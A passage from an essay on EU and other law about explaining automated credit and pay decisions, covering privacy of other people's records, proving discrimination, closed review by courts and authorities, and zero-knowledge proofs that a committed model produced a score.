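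Noise can also give a person who wants to contest a decision a false explanation, while rounding only makes the explanation less precise. A lender might truthfully tell an applicant that their income lowered their score by at least ten points, but with noise added it might report a false figure of 9.3 points. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU required companies to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A lender that sends altered numbers should at least tell applicants that it has altered them, and should use ranges instead if it can.

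### Small groups pay more

Noise that is harmless in the figures for a large group can badly distort those for a small one. Suppose a bank approved half of its 10,000 male applicants and half of its ten applicants from a small minority, and publishes both counts with ε = 1. The noise in each count averages about one person, which changes the men's approval rate by 0.01 percentage points and the minority's by ten.

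Private training has a similar effect on decisions. It caps the influence of each record, which restrains unusual records most, and a small group has few other records to make up for this. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that DP-SGD, a private training method, reduced accuracy much more for under-represented groups, such as darker-skinned faces in a program that guessed people's gender. A faithful explanation of such a model can therefore describe a worse decision.

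The most direct evidence on explanations comes from k-anonymity. Goethals found that explanations lost more detail for the minority group in five of the six datasets, because fewer people share its members' traits and their explanations need wider ranges. The advice worked equally often for both groups, so the minority group's advice was vaguer but not wrong more often. Noise probably also makes individual explanations worse for small groups, but this is less certain because Ezzeddine and colleagues and Ben Hmida and colleagues used brainwaves, Wi-Fi readings and pictures, and did not compare groups of people.

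A company can avoid most of this loss of precision by using group ranges only in explanations that copy other customers' details. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's own details does not need group ranges, so a member of a small minority can get advice as precise as anyone else's, unless a test shows that the model leaks other people's data.

### When a released record is anonymous

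The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company could send an applicant anonymous records without weighing anyone else's rights. Under Recital 26, data is personal if the controller or another person could identify someone from it by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, the time needed and the available technology. Removing names is therefore not enough. If additional information would link a record back to a person, the data is only pseudonymised and is still personal.

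The supervisory authorities' main guidance on anonymisation techniques dates from 2014. In it, the Article 29 Working Party asked whether someone could use a dataset to single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. It considered that k-anonymity prevents singling out but not necessarily linking or inference. In Fiona's case, for example, Lisa could no longer pick her out but could still guess her income. The Working Party thought differential privacy might prevent all three, depending on how a company applies it.

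In Britain, the ICO recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone from the information. This is a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, public records and ordinary enquiries but has no special skills. When a lender explains a decision, the most likely intruder is the applicant, who may know much more than a stranger would, such as who else in her town has borrowed from the lender.

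In *EDPS v SRB*, on 4 September 2025, the CJEU confirmed that whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, transferred the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Banco Santander in 2017 and later invited Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors to comment. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their data.

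The CJEU held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying the people who wrote them, but they remained personal data for the SRB, which held the key. When a controller collects personal data, it must tell people who the recipients will be. This duty depends on the controller's position, so the SRB had to mention Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous for Deloitte.

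If Anna's lender sends her five records without names, they are therefore still personal data for the lender, because it has the files they came from. The lender needs a legal basis for sending them and should have told the borrowers that other applicants might receive such records. Whether they are also personal data for Anna depends on whether she could recognise anyone. The ruling is more helpful when a company gives coded records to an outside expert who cannot find out the names and is not interested in any one borrower.

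In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data, either directly from the model or through queries, is insignificant given all the means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB counts differential privacy in a company's favour and lists resistance to membership inference among the things to test.

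Anna's lender fails this test because its program needs the eight records to run. A bank with a neural network may pass, but if it then opens a website that generates counterfactuals, it should repeat the test with the explanations included, because people have a new way to query the model. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". A guarantee with ε = 1 can let an attacker's confidence in a guess rise from 50% to 73%, or from 1% to 2.7%, and the EDPB's opinion does not settle whether either increase is small enough.

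Under the CCPA's own test, information is "deidentified" if a business cannot reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer or link it to one. The business must also publicly commit not to reidentify the data and contractually require anyone who receives it to follow the same rules. An employer could include those terms in its agreement with an auditor, but could hardly do so in a letter to a rejected applicant. Past employees' records in that letter would therefore probably not qualify as deidentified, even without names.

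### The proposal to narrow the definition

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have written part of this approach into the GDPR. Under the proposed wording, information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could identify them. The Commission would also have gained the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

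The sentence about later recipients goes further than *EDPS v SRB*. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU had held that data can indirectly become personal for its holder when the holder passes it to someone who can identify the people concerned.

The difference could matter for explanations. For example, a lender might hire a software company to write its refusal letters and give it past customers' records with codes instead of names. The company copies Fiona's profile into Lisa's letter, and Lisa recognises her. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the company may have been handling personal data all along, because its letters go to people who might know the customers. Under the Commission's text, it could argue that the records were never personal data in its hands, so the GDPR did not apply to it. The lender, which knows the names, would remain responsible.

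In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. The Council's negotiating position keeps the existing one, but the Commission's wording could still return in the talks with Parliament. For now, a company that removes names from a customer's record has to consider who will read it and what that reader already knows.

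## How can someone show discrimination without seeing how other people were treated?

Anna's lender can truthfully tell her that it would have approved her at just over €32,000, but she still won't know whether it requires the same of men. To find out, she needs to know other applicants' results and which of them were men. If she suspects that the lender marks people down for their ethnic origin or an illness, she needs data on other applicants' ethnic origin or health, which the GDPR protects most strictly, under Article 9.

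### What a claimant has to establish

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, a 2023 law on equal pay for women and men, defines direct and indirect discrimination much as the EU's other equality laws do. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of their sex than another person is, was or would be treated in similar circumstances. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A credit program that takes ten points off every woman's score discriminates directly. If it instead takes ten points off every part-time worker's score, it discriminates indirectly if the deduction mostly affects women and the lender cannot justify it.

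People who sue normally have to prove their whole case, but EU equality law shifts part of that burden. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side has to prove that it did not discriminate. At work, this rule covers discrimination based on sex, ethnic origin, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. For services such as loans, EU law covers only sex and racial or ethnic origin, though many countries' laws cover more grounds.

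The facts a claimant needs at the start are usually in the other side's files, and an explanation of the decision about the claimant may not supply them. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on fairness, privacy and explanations. Some of the studies it describes produced fair-looking explanations for an unfair model, and others produced explanations that wrongly made a fair model look discriminatory. Counterfactuals can also require more effort from one group than from another, for example from members of a minority trying to reverse a loan refusal, and nobody could see that difference from a single letter.

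### A rejected student and his rivals' files

Patrick Kelly, a teacher in Dublin, applied to University College Dublin (UCD) in December 2001 for a master's degree in social work. UCD turned him down the following March. He complained of sex discrimination, arguing that he was better qualified than the least-qualified woman to whom UCD had offered a place. In 2006 an Irish equality officer decided that he had not established facts that would support even a presumption of discrimination. For his appeal, Kelly asked for the application forms UCD had kept, the documents attached to them and those candidates' scoring sheets. UCD offered part of this information but refused to hand over unredacted files.

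In *Patrick Kelly v National University of Ireland* (2011), the CJEU held that EU law did not entitle Kelly to information about the other applicants' qualifications. He first had to establish facts that suggested discrimination. But the court added that a refusal to disclose could undermine the purpose of the rules on proof, and it left the Irish court to check whether that had happened. It also held that data protection law can limit any access a claimant gets.

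In May 2012 the Irish High Court decided that the other applicants' right to confidentiality outweighed Kelly's interest in unredacted documents, according to the legal database vLex's *Kelly v National University of Ireland & Director of the Equality Tribunal* (2012). This was more than ten years after UCD rejected him. The Irish Times' *ECJ ruled against applicant in 10-year-old case* reported that he had turned down a provisional place in August 2002.

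### An employer that told an applicant nothing

Galina Meister, a Russian engineer born in 1961, applied to the German company Speech Design for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her without an interview, advertised the post again and rejected her again, giving no reason either time. She sued for discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of whoever got the job so that she could show she was better qualified.

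*Judgment in Case C-415/10* (2012), a CJEU press release, explains that an applicant who plausibly meets a job's requirements has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else. However, an employer's refusal to give any information may be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination. The CJEU said the German judges could also consider that the employer, Speech Design, did not dispute that the applicant, Meister, had the necessary expertise, and that it never invited her to an interview despite advertising the post twice.

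The German Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in April 2013 because she had presented no other sign of discrimination, and the company's silence could not replace one, according to the law firm Orrick's *Germany* (2013). The court's own summary of the ruling, reprinted in Betriebs-Berater (2013), is slightly less strict. A refusal can count if the applicant points to concrete signs of discrimination and shows that she could prove it only with the missing information, or if she shows why the refusal suggests discrimination, either alone or together with the other circumstances.

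### How far the two rulings apply to a program's decision

In both cases, people chose between the applicants, years before the GDPR applied. Today, someone rejected by a program can ask for the logic that the company actually applied. If Speech Design had used such a program, Meister could have learned which criteria counted against her. She still could not have demanded the successful candidate's file, because Article 15 gives her access only to data about herself.

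Courts should count silence more heavily against a company that owes an explanation. Speech Design had no legal duty to give Meister its reasons, whereas a lender that ignores Anna's request breaks the GDPR. No court appears to have ruled on whether that breach helps to establish a presumption of discrimination, but the reasoning in *Meister* supports the idea that it does. On the German view, Anna would probably still need some other sign of discrimination, such as a friend with similar finances who got the loan.

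A bad explanation can also help a claimant. In June 2012 the German Federal Labour Court held that false, shifting or contradictory reasons can be a sign of discrimination, according to the legal publisher Haufe. In CK's case, a phone company refused her as unlikely to pay, and the credit agency then told her that her score was very good. CK did not claim discrimination, but someone who did could have relied on that contradiction.

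The CJEU's ruling in *Danfoss* (1989) comes closest to the problem of a program that nobody can explain. Staff at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, could not tell how it calculated their individual pay supplements. The court put the burden of proof on the employer because the pay system totally lacked transparency. Recital 52 of the Pay Transparency Directive cites the ruling as shifting the burden regardless of the worker's own evidence, but in *Danfoss* the women first had to show that they earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. A court could apply the same idea to a neural network that sets pay, but the claimant would still need some figures about her colleagues.

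An expert can also test a program by entering Kelly's data again with "female" in place of "male", which nobody could do with UCD's selectors. This test doesn't require any rival's file. It detects a program that uses sex directly, but would miss one that takes points off part-time workers.

### Averages in place of colleagues' files

Under Article 7 of the Pay Transparency Directive, a worker can ask, before going to court, for her own pay level and the average pay levels of women and of men who do the same work or work of equal value. The employer has two months to answer. This right applies whether a manager or a program sets the pay.

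Under Article 9, employers with at least 100 workers must also report their pay gaps between women and men, the larger ones from June 2027. An employer must examine its pay together with the workers' representatives if women's and men's average pay differs by 5% or more in any category of workers and the employer neither justifies the difference nor removes it within six months.

An employer that breaches these duties must prove that it did not discriminate, unless it shows that the breach was minor and clearly unintentional. This goes well beyond *Meister*, in which the employer's silence was only one factor. In court, the judge must be able to order the employer to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, and must be able to protect that information.

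The right to average pay figures would not have helped Kelly or Meister, because it covers pay and applies only to people who already work for the employer. The directive gives job applicants the starting salary or its range, but nothing about the person who was hired. It also doesn't help someone who was refused a loan.

### What two averages reveal about one man

Suppose Eva works with five men who do the same job, and asks for the averages in March. The men earn €3,200 a month on average. Jan, one of the five, leaves in May. In June she asks again, and the remaining four, whose pay has not changed, average €3,150. She can now calculate what Jan earned:

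$$5 \times 3{,}200 - 4 \times 3{,}150 = 16{,}000 - 12{,}600 = 3{,}400$$

Neither answer mentions Jan, and each would be fairly harmless alone. In a smaller group, though, a single average is enough to expose someone. If only two men do the job, either can work out the other's pay from the average and his own payslip. If there is only one, the average is his pay.

Rounding helps a little. If the employer had rounded both averages to the nearest €50, Eva would know only that Jan earned between €3,175 and €3,625. A rule against giving averages for fewer than five people would have blocked the June figure, but the same subtraction would still work when a group shrinks from six to five.

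Differential privacy adds random noise to the answer, which protects Jan better but makes the answer useless for a group this small. If everyone knows that the job pays between €2,000 and €6,000, one man's pay can change the average of five men by up to €800. With ε = 1, the average size of the noise would also be €800, far more than the gap Eva is looking for. For a group of 500 men, it would be only €8.

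When an answer would directly or indirectly reveal an identifiable worker's pay, as it can in a small group, Article 12(3) of the directive lets member states restrict that information to the workers' representatives, the labour inspectorate or the equality body, a public institution that helps victims of discrimination. The representatives or the equality body then advise Eva on whether she has a claim, without telling her what any individual colleague earns. She has to trust their advice because she can't see the figures herself.

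Member states can choose whether to adopt this protection. In those that don't, Eva may receive the averages herself, subject to the GDPR. The employer may forbid her to use them except to exercise her right to equal pay, but that doesn't stop her from learning what Jan earned.

### Few countries have put the directive into national law

Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into their own law. By 18 September, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had done so fully, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had done so partly. Germany, Austria and four other countries had not published a draft, and the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings against any late country. AusztriaHirek.hu's *Ausztria késik a bérátláthatósági irányelvvel* (2026) still counted five countries that had fully written the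 directive into law as of 5 November.

Spain followed with a decree-law that took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Littler's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026). Such a decree lapses unless the lower house of parliament confirms it.

An employee cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private employer. If Eva works for a company in Germany, she has to rely on the older German rules for now. If her employer were a public body, she could rely on a sufficiently clear provision of the directive.

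### Why a company may be unable to test its own program

Employers can produce averages by sex relatively easily, because they know their workers' sex and Article 9 of the GDPR does not list sex among the special categories of data. The Pay Transparency Directive recognises discrimination on a combination of grounds, such as sex and ethnic origin, but does not require employers to collect data on grounds other than sex. If an employer paid Black women less than all its other staff, its averages by sex might not show it.

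A bank that wants to check its credit program for ethnic bias needs to know each applicant's ethnic group. It usually does not have this data, and Article 9 forbids collecting it unless an exception applies. The bank could ask applicants for explicit consent, but many will refuse, perhaps those who expect worse treatment, and the rest may not be representative. It could guess from names or addresses, but the CJEU reads Article 9 to cover data from which someone can infer ethnic origin. Guessing creates the same legal problem and adds mistakes. Removing ethnic origin from the program's inputs does not prevent bias either, because the program can still use districts or first names as proxies.

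A specific exception in British law allows a controller to use data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, provided it does not use the data to make decisions about the people concerned. Those people can object in writing.

### Article 10(5) of the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10(5) allows them to use special categories of data for this in exceptional cases, if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider may do so only if:

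- it cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data;
- it limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
- it gives access only to authorised people and documents that access;
- it does not pass the data to anyone else or let them see it;
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
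- it records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

These conditions protect the people in the test data, but they also make it harder for others to use that data to prove discrimination. A rejected applicant could learn the test results but could not obtain the records behind them under this provision. By the time she sues, the provider may have deleted them. California, by contrast, requires employers to keep the data from automated decisions for four years.

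The exception in Article 10(5) of the AI Act also does not cover a bank that buys a credit program from a developer. The Act calls the bank a deployer and the developer a provider, and only providers may use the exception, even though the bank's applicants are the people the program might misjudge.

### The proposal to widen the exception

In the AI Act part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. Deployers and companies with AI systems and models that are not high-risk could use it too. The Commission also dropped the word "strictly" before "necessary". The safeguards would stay largely the same.

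In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity and to allow the wider use only where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm. The Council restored strict necessity in its negotiating position in March. Lawmakers reached a provisional deal on the whole package in May, with Parliament's vote due in June. The package postpones the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 10, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Commission placed Article 4a among general provisions that already apply. If the adopted law keeps that placement, companies can use the new exception before Article 10 requires them to look for bias.

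Supporters of a wider exception argue that a company cannot correct a bias it is not allowed to measure. This argument is strong for deployers, because a program may treat two groups alike in the developer's tests but differently among one bank's customers, and only the bank can find that out.

The argument against an exception for bias testing is that every test creates another collection of sensitive data that a thief could steal or the company could misuse. Members of minorities, whose records already leak more easily from some explanations, would bear most of this risk. An exception for any AI system could also encourage companies to collect data on ethnic origin or health for products that have little effect on people, and to justify it as bias testing.

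Extending the exception to deployers of high-risk systems therefore seems justified. Dropping "strictly" is harder to defend, since a bank that needs the data can document that need, and the word mainly stops companies that have an alternative.

### What group statistics can prove

Suppose a court obtains figures on 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied to one lender. The lender approved 72% of the men and 56% of the women.

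| | Men who applied | Men approved | Women who applied | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 800 | 640 (80%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Large loans | 200 | 80 (40%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |
| All loans | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

With groups this large, a gap of 16 percentage points is almost certainly not due to chance, but the total does not show that the lender treated women worse than men in a comparable situation. Women asked for more large loans, which the lender refuses more often, and it approved both sexes at the same rate for loans of the same size. Anna would suspect the wrong thing if she had only the total. The lender would still have to justify its stricter rule for large loans if that rule put women at a particular disadvantage.

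Comparing only similar applicants makes the groups smaller, so chance has a larger effect. If the lender approved 18 of 25 men and 14 of 25 women, the approval rates would again be 72% and 56%, but a gap of that size would appear roughly three times in ten even if the lender treated both groups alike. A small minority may therefore never have enough cases to prove a real difference, and publishing its few results would put its members' privacy at the greatest risk.

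Courts can also reject a comparison because it uses the wrong group. In a June 2012 case reported by Haufe, one site of a German company employed nobody of non-German origin, while the company as a whole employed people from 13 nations. The Federal Labour Court did not consider this a meaningful sign of discrimination at that site. It accepted that statistics can be evidence but held that a group's under-representation is not necessarily enough.

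Suppose the gap in approval rates, 72% for men and 56% for women, remains after the court has compared loans of the same size and applicants with similar finances. The lender refused 440 of the 1,000 women, but would have refused only 280 at the men's rate. If no woman was approved because she was a woman, 160 of the refused women, or 36%, would have been approved if they had been men. The figures don't show which ones, so on this evidence alone, any one refused woman would probably have been refused anyway.

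She can still win, because EU law does not require her to prove the whole case from the figures. If the figures are strong enough for a presumption of direct discrimination, the lender must prove that her sex played no part in its decision. The most convincing way to do that is to show what its program would have decided for a man with the same data. For indirect discrimination, the comparison between groups is the main evidence. She must show that a rule disadvantages women and that the lender applied it to her. The lender must then justify the rule.

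## Who can check the data in place of the person affected?

Somebody has to go through 2,000 files to compare how a lender treated 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but the woman who suspects discrimination need not do it herself. A judge, a supervisory authority, an expert or her lawyer can read the files and tell her the result. In such a closed review, she has to trust whoever read them. Cryptographers have developed proofs that could reduce that need for trust.

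### A staff register in a Swedish building dispute

The procedure that the CJEU adopted for explanations comes from a dispute over a construction bill. Norra Stockholm Bygg had built offices for Per Nycander AB and sued for the unpaid balance. Nycander replied that the builder's staff had worked fewer hours than it had billed for. Swedish building sites must keep an electronic register of who worked when, so that tax inspectors can find undeclared work. Nycander asked for a court order to produce 16 months of this register. The builder objected that the workers' data had been collected for a different purpose.

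In *Norra Stockholm Bygg AB v Per Nycander AB* (2023), the CJEU held that the GDPR applies when a court orders a party to produce a document containing workers' personal data. The court must therefore weigh the workers' interests, which Swedish judges normally ignored in these decisions. The court may itself examine the data before deciding. It must then consider whether less intrusive evidence, such as testimony from selected witnesses, would be enough. If the other side needs only part of the data, the court must consider protective measures such as replacing names with codes, limiting public access to the file, or forbidding the parties to use the data outside the lawsuit.

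The Swedish Supreme Court's *Case no. Ö 1750-20* ended the dispute over the register in December 2023, nearly four years after the appeal court's decision. Nycander got the names and working hours but not the national identity numbers, because it had not explained in detail why it needed those numbers. The judges did not consider the rest of the data highly sensitive, and the workers had little at stake in an argument about a bill.

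A judge could follow the same steps in a dispute between Anna and her lender, but would probably release different data. Nycander wanted to know who had been on site. Anna doesn't need the borrowers' names, but she does need their incomes and missed payments, which they would most want to keep private. The judge might give her the five incomes with codes in place of names, or keep the records and have someone else check them.

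Nothing in the Swedish decision suggests that the workers had a say. The builder argued for their privacy, but it was also defending its bill. A lender that invokes its customers' privacy has a similar interest in keeping their records out of court, so a judge has reason to read the records before accepting the argument.

### Why rules for business secrets fit personal data badly

Article 9 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, as the CJEU quoted it in CK's case, lets a judge protect a trade secret by limiting who reads the documents and attends the hearings, and by giving everyone else a version of the judgment without the secret passages. People who learn the secret may not use or disclose it, even after the case ends. The article applies only to lawsuits about the misuse of trade secrets, so it could serve only as a model in Anna's situation.

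But the article always admits at least one person from each party. A company can send an engineer or a manager. Anna is her own party, so she would read the borrowers' records herself, and she might live next door to one of the borrowers.

A duty of confidentiality protects a formula fairly well, because the owner loses little if a competitor's engineer knows it but may not use it. It protects a borrower much less, because the borrower loses some privacy as soon as a neighbour reads about the default, even if the neighbour never mentions it. To protect the borrowers, a judge would have to let Anna's lawyer, but not Anna, see the data, which goes further than Article 9 allows for trade secrets.

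### Do supervisory authorities have the staff and skills?

A supervisory authority can check the data for the person affected, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain any personal data necessary for its work. Article 54 requires its staff to keep confidential information secret, even after they leave. Anna can complain to the authority for free. It must tell her the outcome, and she can go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

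Antunes (2025), in a practitioner's commentary on CK's case, expects authorities to share summaries, redacted documents or anonymised material with people in her position, though the judgment does not list these options. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade secrets*, the judgment is likely to raise questions about when and how companies should refer disputed data. The Austrian authority's letter of March 2025 appears to be the only public guidance from an authority on such material.

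*Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in 2024, found that data protection authorities have too little money and too few staff to do their job fully, and that the AI Act will add to their work. FRA's full report also covers the authorities' narrow range of investigative techniques, the large number of complaints and their lack of expertise on new technologies.

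More recent reports describe attempts to fill the gap in expertise, but they don't establish whether these are enough. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers its Support Pool of Experts, which national authorities can draw on when they lack a specialist. Those authorities also have plenty of other work, including 414 new cross-border cases recorded in the EDPB's register in 2025. The EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes investment in specialised expertise for supervising AI, but the EDPS oversees EU institutions, not lenders.

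How much the shortage matters depends on the test. An official who has the formula and the 25 sample cases from Vienna could recalculate the scores in a spreadsheet. Running a neural network on invented applicants takes someone who can program. To check a suspicion that a lender handed over a different program from the one it uses, the authority needs specialists and perhaps the original training data. Many authorities can probably do the spreadsheet check. The harder tests would have to wait in a queue with other work, and one Austrian complaint about a credit agency took more than six years.

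### Court-appointed experts

The expert in Vienna could have told CK how many of the 25 sample scores the formula reproduced, without showing her the cases. An expert could likewise open the account of the borrower who earns €33,000 and tell Anna whether that borrower defaulted.

National law decides who pays for the expert. In many civil courts, the party who wants the evidence pays in advance and recovers the money only if they win. CK's phone contract would have cost €120 a year, much less than an expert is likely to charge for examining a scoring system. An official expert or legal aid can solve this problem, but neither is available everywhere.

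### Data rooms and protective orders

A data room is a place, physical or online, where selected people can read documents but not take them away. Grant and Wischik note that biotechnology companies use data rooms to show secrets to potential investors. They also cite a merger case in which the European Commission let outside lawyers for UPS examine confidential extracts from internal documents.

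The Commission blocked UPS's takeover of its Dutch rival TNT partly on the basis of a statistical model of prices. In 2017 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had changed the model without showing UPS the final version. UPS had lawyers and economists, but they could not contest calculations they had not seen. For the same reason, if a lender opens a data room for Anna's lawyer, the room has to contain the version of the program that refused her.

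American courts often use protective orders, which limit who may see evidence and what they may do with it. In a 2019 dispute between Uniloc and Microsoft, a federal court in California granted one partly because of the GDPR, according to Grant and Wischik. If Anna sued a Californian employer for discrimination, a judge could let only her lawyers and experts see the other applicants' records.

### Auditors hired by the company

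A company can also pay an independent auditor to examine its program. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring this of employers that use automated hiring tools. They must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary showing how often the tools select people of each sex and of each race or ethnic group.

An applicant can learn something about the tool from such an audit, but not whether it scored her correctly. The auditor also depends on the company for the fee and often for the data. In the EU, the AI Act's exception for bias testing does not allow a provider to show records on ethnic origin or health to anyone else, including an outside auditor.

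| Who checks | Who sees other people's records | Who pays | What Anna learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | the judge, and her side if the judge allows it | usually the loser, under national rules | the judgment and any records the judge releases |
| Supervisory authority | officials with a duty of secrecy | the public | the outcome and whatever access the authority orders |
| Court-appointed expert | the expert and usually the judge | the parties or the state | the expert's findings |
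| Lawyer in a data room | her lawyer and perhaps her own expert | usually the company for the room, Anna for her lawyer | her lawyer's conclusions |
| Auditor | the auditor | the company | general results, if the company publishes them |

### Did the people in the records agree to this?

Grant and Wischik object to closed review because the people in the records have not necessarily agreed to it. They also expect that someone whose data is disclosed in such a case will eventually sue.

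*Norra Stockholm Bygg*, decided more than two years after Grant and Wischik's article appeared, answers much of the point about consent. The Swedish workers had not consented either, but the CJEU held that a court may use data collected for another purpose if national law provides for it and the use is necessary and proportionate, for example to protect court proceedings or enforce civil claims. Courts therefore do not need the exception that Grant and Wischik looked for in Article 89 of the GDPR, which covers archives, research and statistics. They had found it uncertain whether that article extends to lawsuits.

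A lender that voluntarily opens a data room or sends customer files to an auditor is in a weaker legal position than one acting under a court order, because it needs its own legal basis for sharing the data.

Personal data can leak even when a court has a legal basis for receiving it, but judges can reduce that risk by asking for fewer records. The CJEU's preference for selected witnesses over a whole register suggests that 25 sampled cases are easier to justify than an entire customer database, if they are enough for the test. But if a lawsuit is about rare errors or a small minority, a sample that size may contain no relevant cases.

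### Arguing against evidence one cannot see

Closed review is hardest to defend when the hidden records count against the person who asked for the check. If an expert tells the judge that other customers' cases confirm the lender's explanation, and the judge dismisses Anna's claim, she has lost because of evidence she could not read. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, the CJEU linked the right to a fair trial with equality between the parties, and held that they must be able to access the evidence they need to prove their case, including other people's data.

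The Vienna court had the same worry about its own proposal. In his opinion for the CJEU, Advocate General Richard de la Tour still recommended that companies send such data to a court or authority, which should take the data's confidentiality into account.

Anna could receive a summary of what the expert did and found, including the cases that did not fit. The CJEU required something similar in *ZZ* (2013), about a man whom Britain had refused entry on security grounds. It accepted that judges may withhold secret evidence where this is strictly necessary, but required them to tell him at least the essence of the grounds. Anna should also be able to propose tests beforehand. If she suspects that the lender marks down certain districts, an expert who doesn't know this may test only income.

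A lawyer with a duty of secrecy could also read the records for the person affected. British security cases use special advocates, who see the secret evidence but generally cannot discuss it with the person afterwards. This is a serious handicap when the evidence is about that person, because only they can say, for example, that they were somewhere else on the day in question.

Anna loses less by this arrangement, because the records are about strangers and she usually knows nothing that would help her lawyer interpret them. She could help if she recognised a borrower, but the secrecy is meant to prevent that harm. Disputes at work are different because the employee may know the people in the records. Eva, who wants to know why a male colleague earns more, may know that his impressive job title involves no extra duties, and her lawyer could not learn that from the payroll. The case for showing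 Eva at least some of the data is therefore stronger than the case for showing Anna the borrowers' files.

### A proof in place of the records

In every form of closed review, Anna has to trust the reviewer instead of the lender. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. This cryptographic method lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The lender could use it to show that a particular program, fixed in advance, produced Anna's score.

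The lender first publishes a commitment, which is a code computed from its program and some random numbers. Nobody can work out the program from the commitment, and the lender cannot later find a different program that fits it.

For a simple formula, Anna could check the result with a little arithmetic. Suppose the lender gives *w*₁ points for every €1,000 of income and *w*₂ points for every missed payment, where *w*₁ is 2 and *w*₂ is −3. It keeps both weights secret, picks random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂, and publishes:

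$$C_1 = g^{w_1}h^{r_1}, \qquad C_2 = g^{w_2}h^{r_2}$$

Here *g* and *h* are public values in a special kind of arithmetic, in which it is easy to raise a number to a power but practically impossible to work back to the power. Anna earns €31,000 and has missed two payments, so her score is 2 × 31 − 3 × 2 = 56. The lender sends her the 56 and one more number, *R* = 31*r*₁ + 2*r*₂. Her software then checks whether:

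$$C_1^{31}\,C_2^{2} = g^{56}\,h^{R}$$

The left side uses only the published codes and Anna's own data. By the rules for powers, it equals *g* raised to 31*w*₁ + 2*w*₂, times *h* raised to 31*r*₁ + 2*r*₂, so the two sides match if the score is right. If the lender had told her the score was 50 instead, it could not in practice have found an *R* that made them match. Anna learns nothing about the weights beyond what the score already reveals. Applicants who compared enough scores could work out a formula this simple even without the proof.

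A neural network also contains steps that are not plain additions, such as setting negative values to zero. Proof software breaks the whole calculation into many small equations and proves that all of them hold. *zkCNN* (Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang, 2021) showed that this was feasible for an image-recognition network with 15 million weights. Generating a proof for one result took 88.3 seconds, the proof took up 341 kilobytes, and checking it took about 0.06 seconds. A credit model with a few dozen inputs is usually far smaller than that network. The lender does the computing needed to generate the proof.

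The same technique can cover explanations. Critics such as Bordt and colleagues object that a company can choose whichever explanation suits it. *ExpProof* (2025), by Chhavi Yadav and colleagues, addresses this by having the company prove that it computed an explanation with a fixed version of the LIME method on the program it had committed to. This stops the company from swapping the method or the program afterwards, but it doesn't show that LIME explains the decision well.

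### What a proof would have changed in Vienna

If the credit agency had published a commitment before scoring anyone, and attached a proof to each score, CK could have checked her own score without seeing the other customers' cases that the expert wanted. The agency could also have proved a counterfactual, for example that an address in another district would have produced a higher score.

The agency would have had to commit to its formula before the phone company refused her. If it commits only after a complaint, it can choose any formula that fits the result, so disputes over earlier decisions still need documented cases or a dated copy of the program.

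The proof also would not have explained why CK could not get a €10 contract despite a very good score. It would have shown that the committed formula produced the score, but not that the phone company received it. To show that, the phone company would have to tell CK which score it had used and pass on the accompanying proof.

Proofs also cannot detect false records. Anna's lender could commit to its eight borrowers' data and prove that three of the five nearest to her had defaulted, without revealing anyone's income. The proof would still be valid if an employee had entered one of those defaults by mistake.

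A lender's proofs can replace only part of an authority's check for discrimination. The lender could prove that its program would have given Anna the same score if she were a man, which would rule out a deduction for being a woman but not one for working part-time. It could also prove the approval rates for men and women in a committed customer file without revealing the file, but an authority would still have to check a sample of the customers to make sure they exist.

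### Looking up a counterfactual in secret

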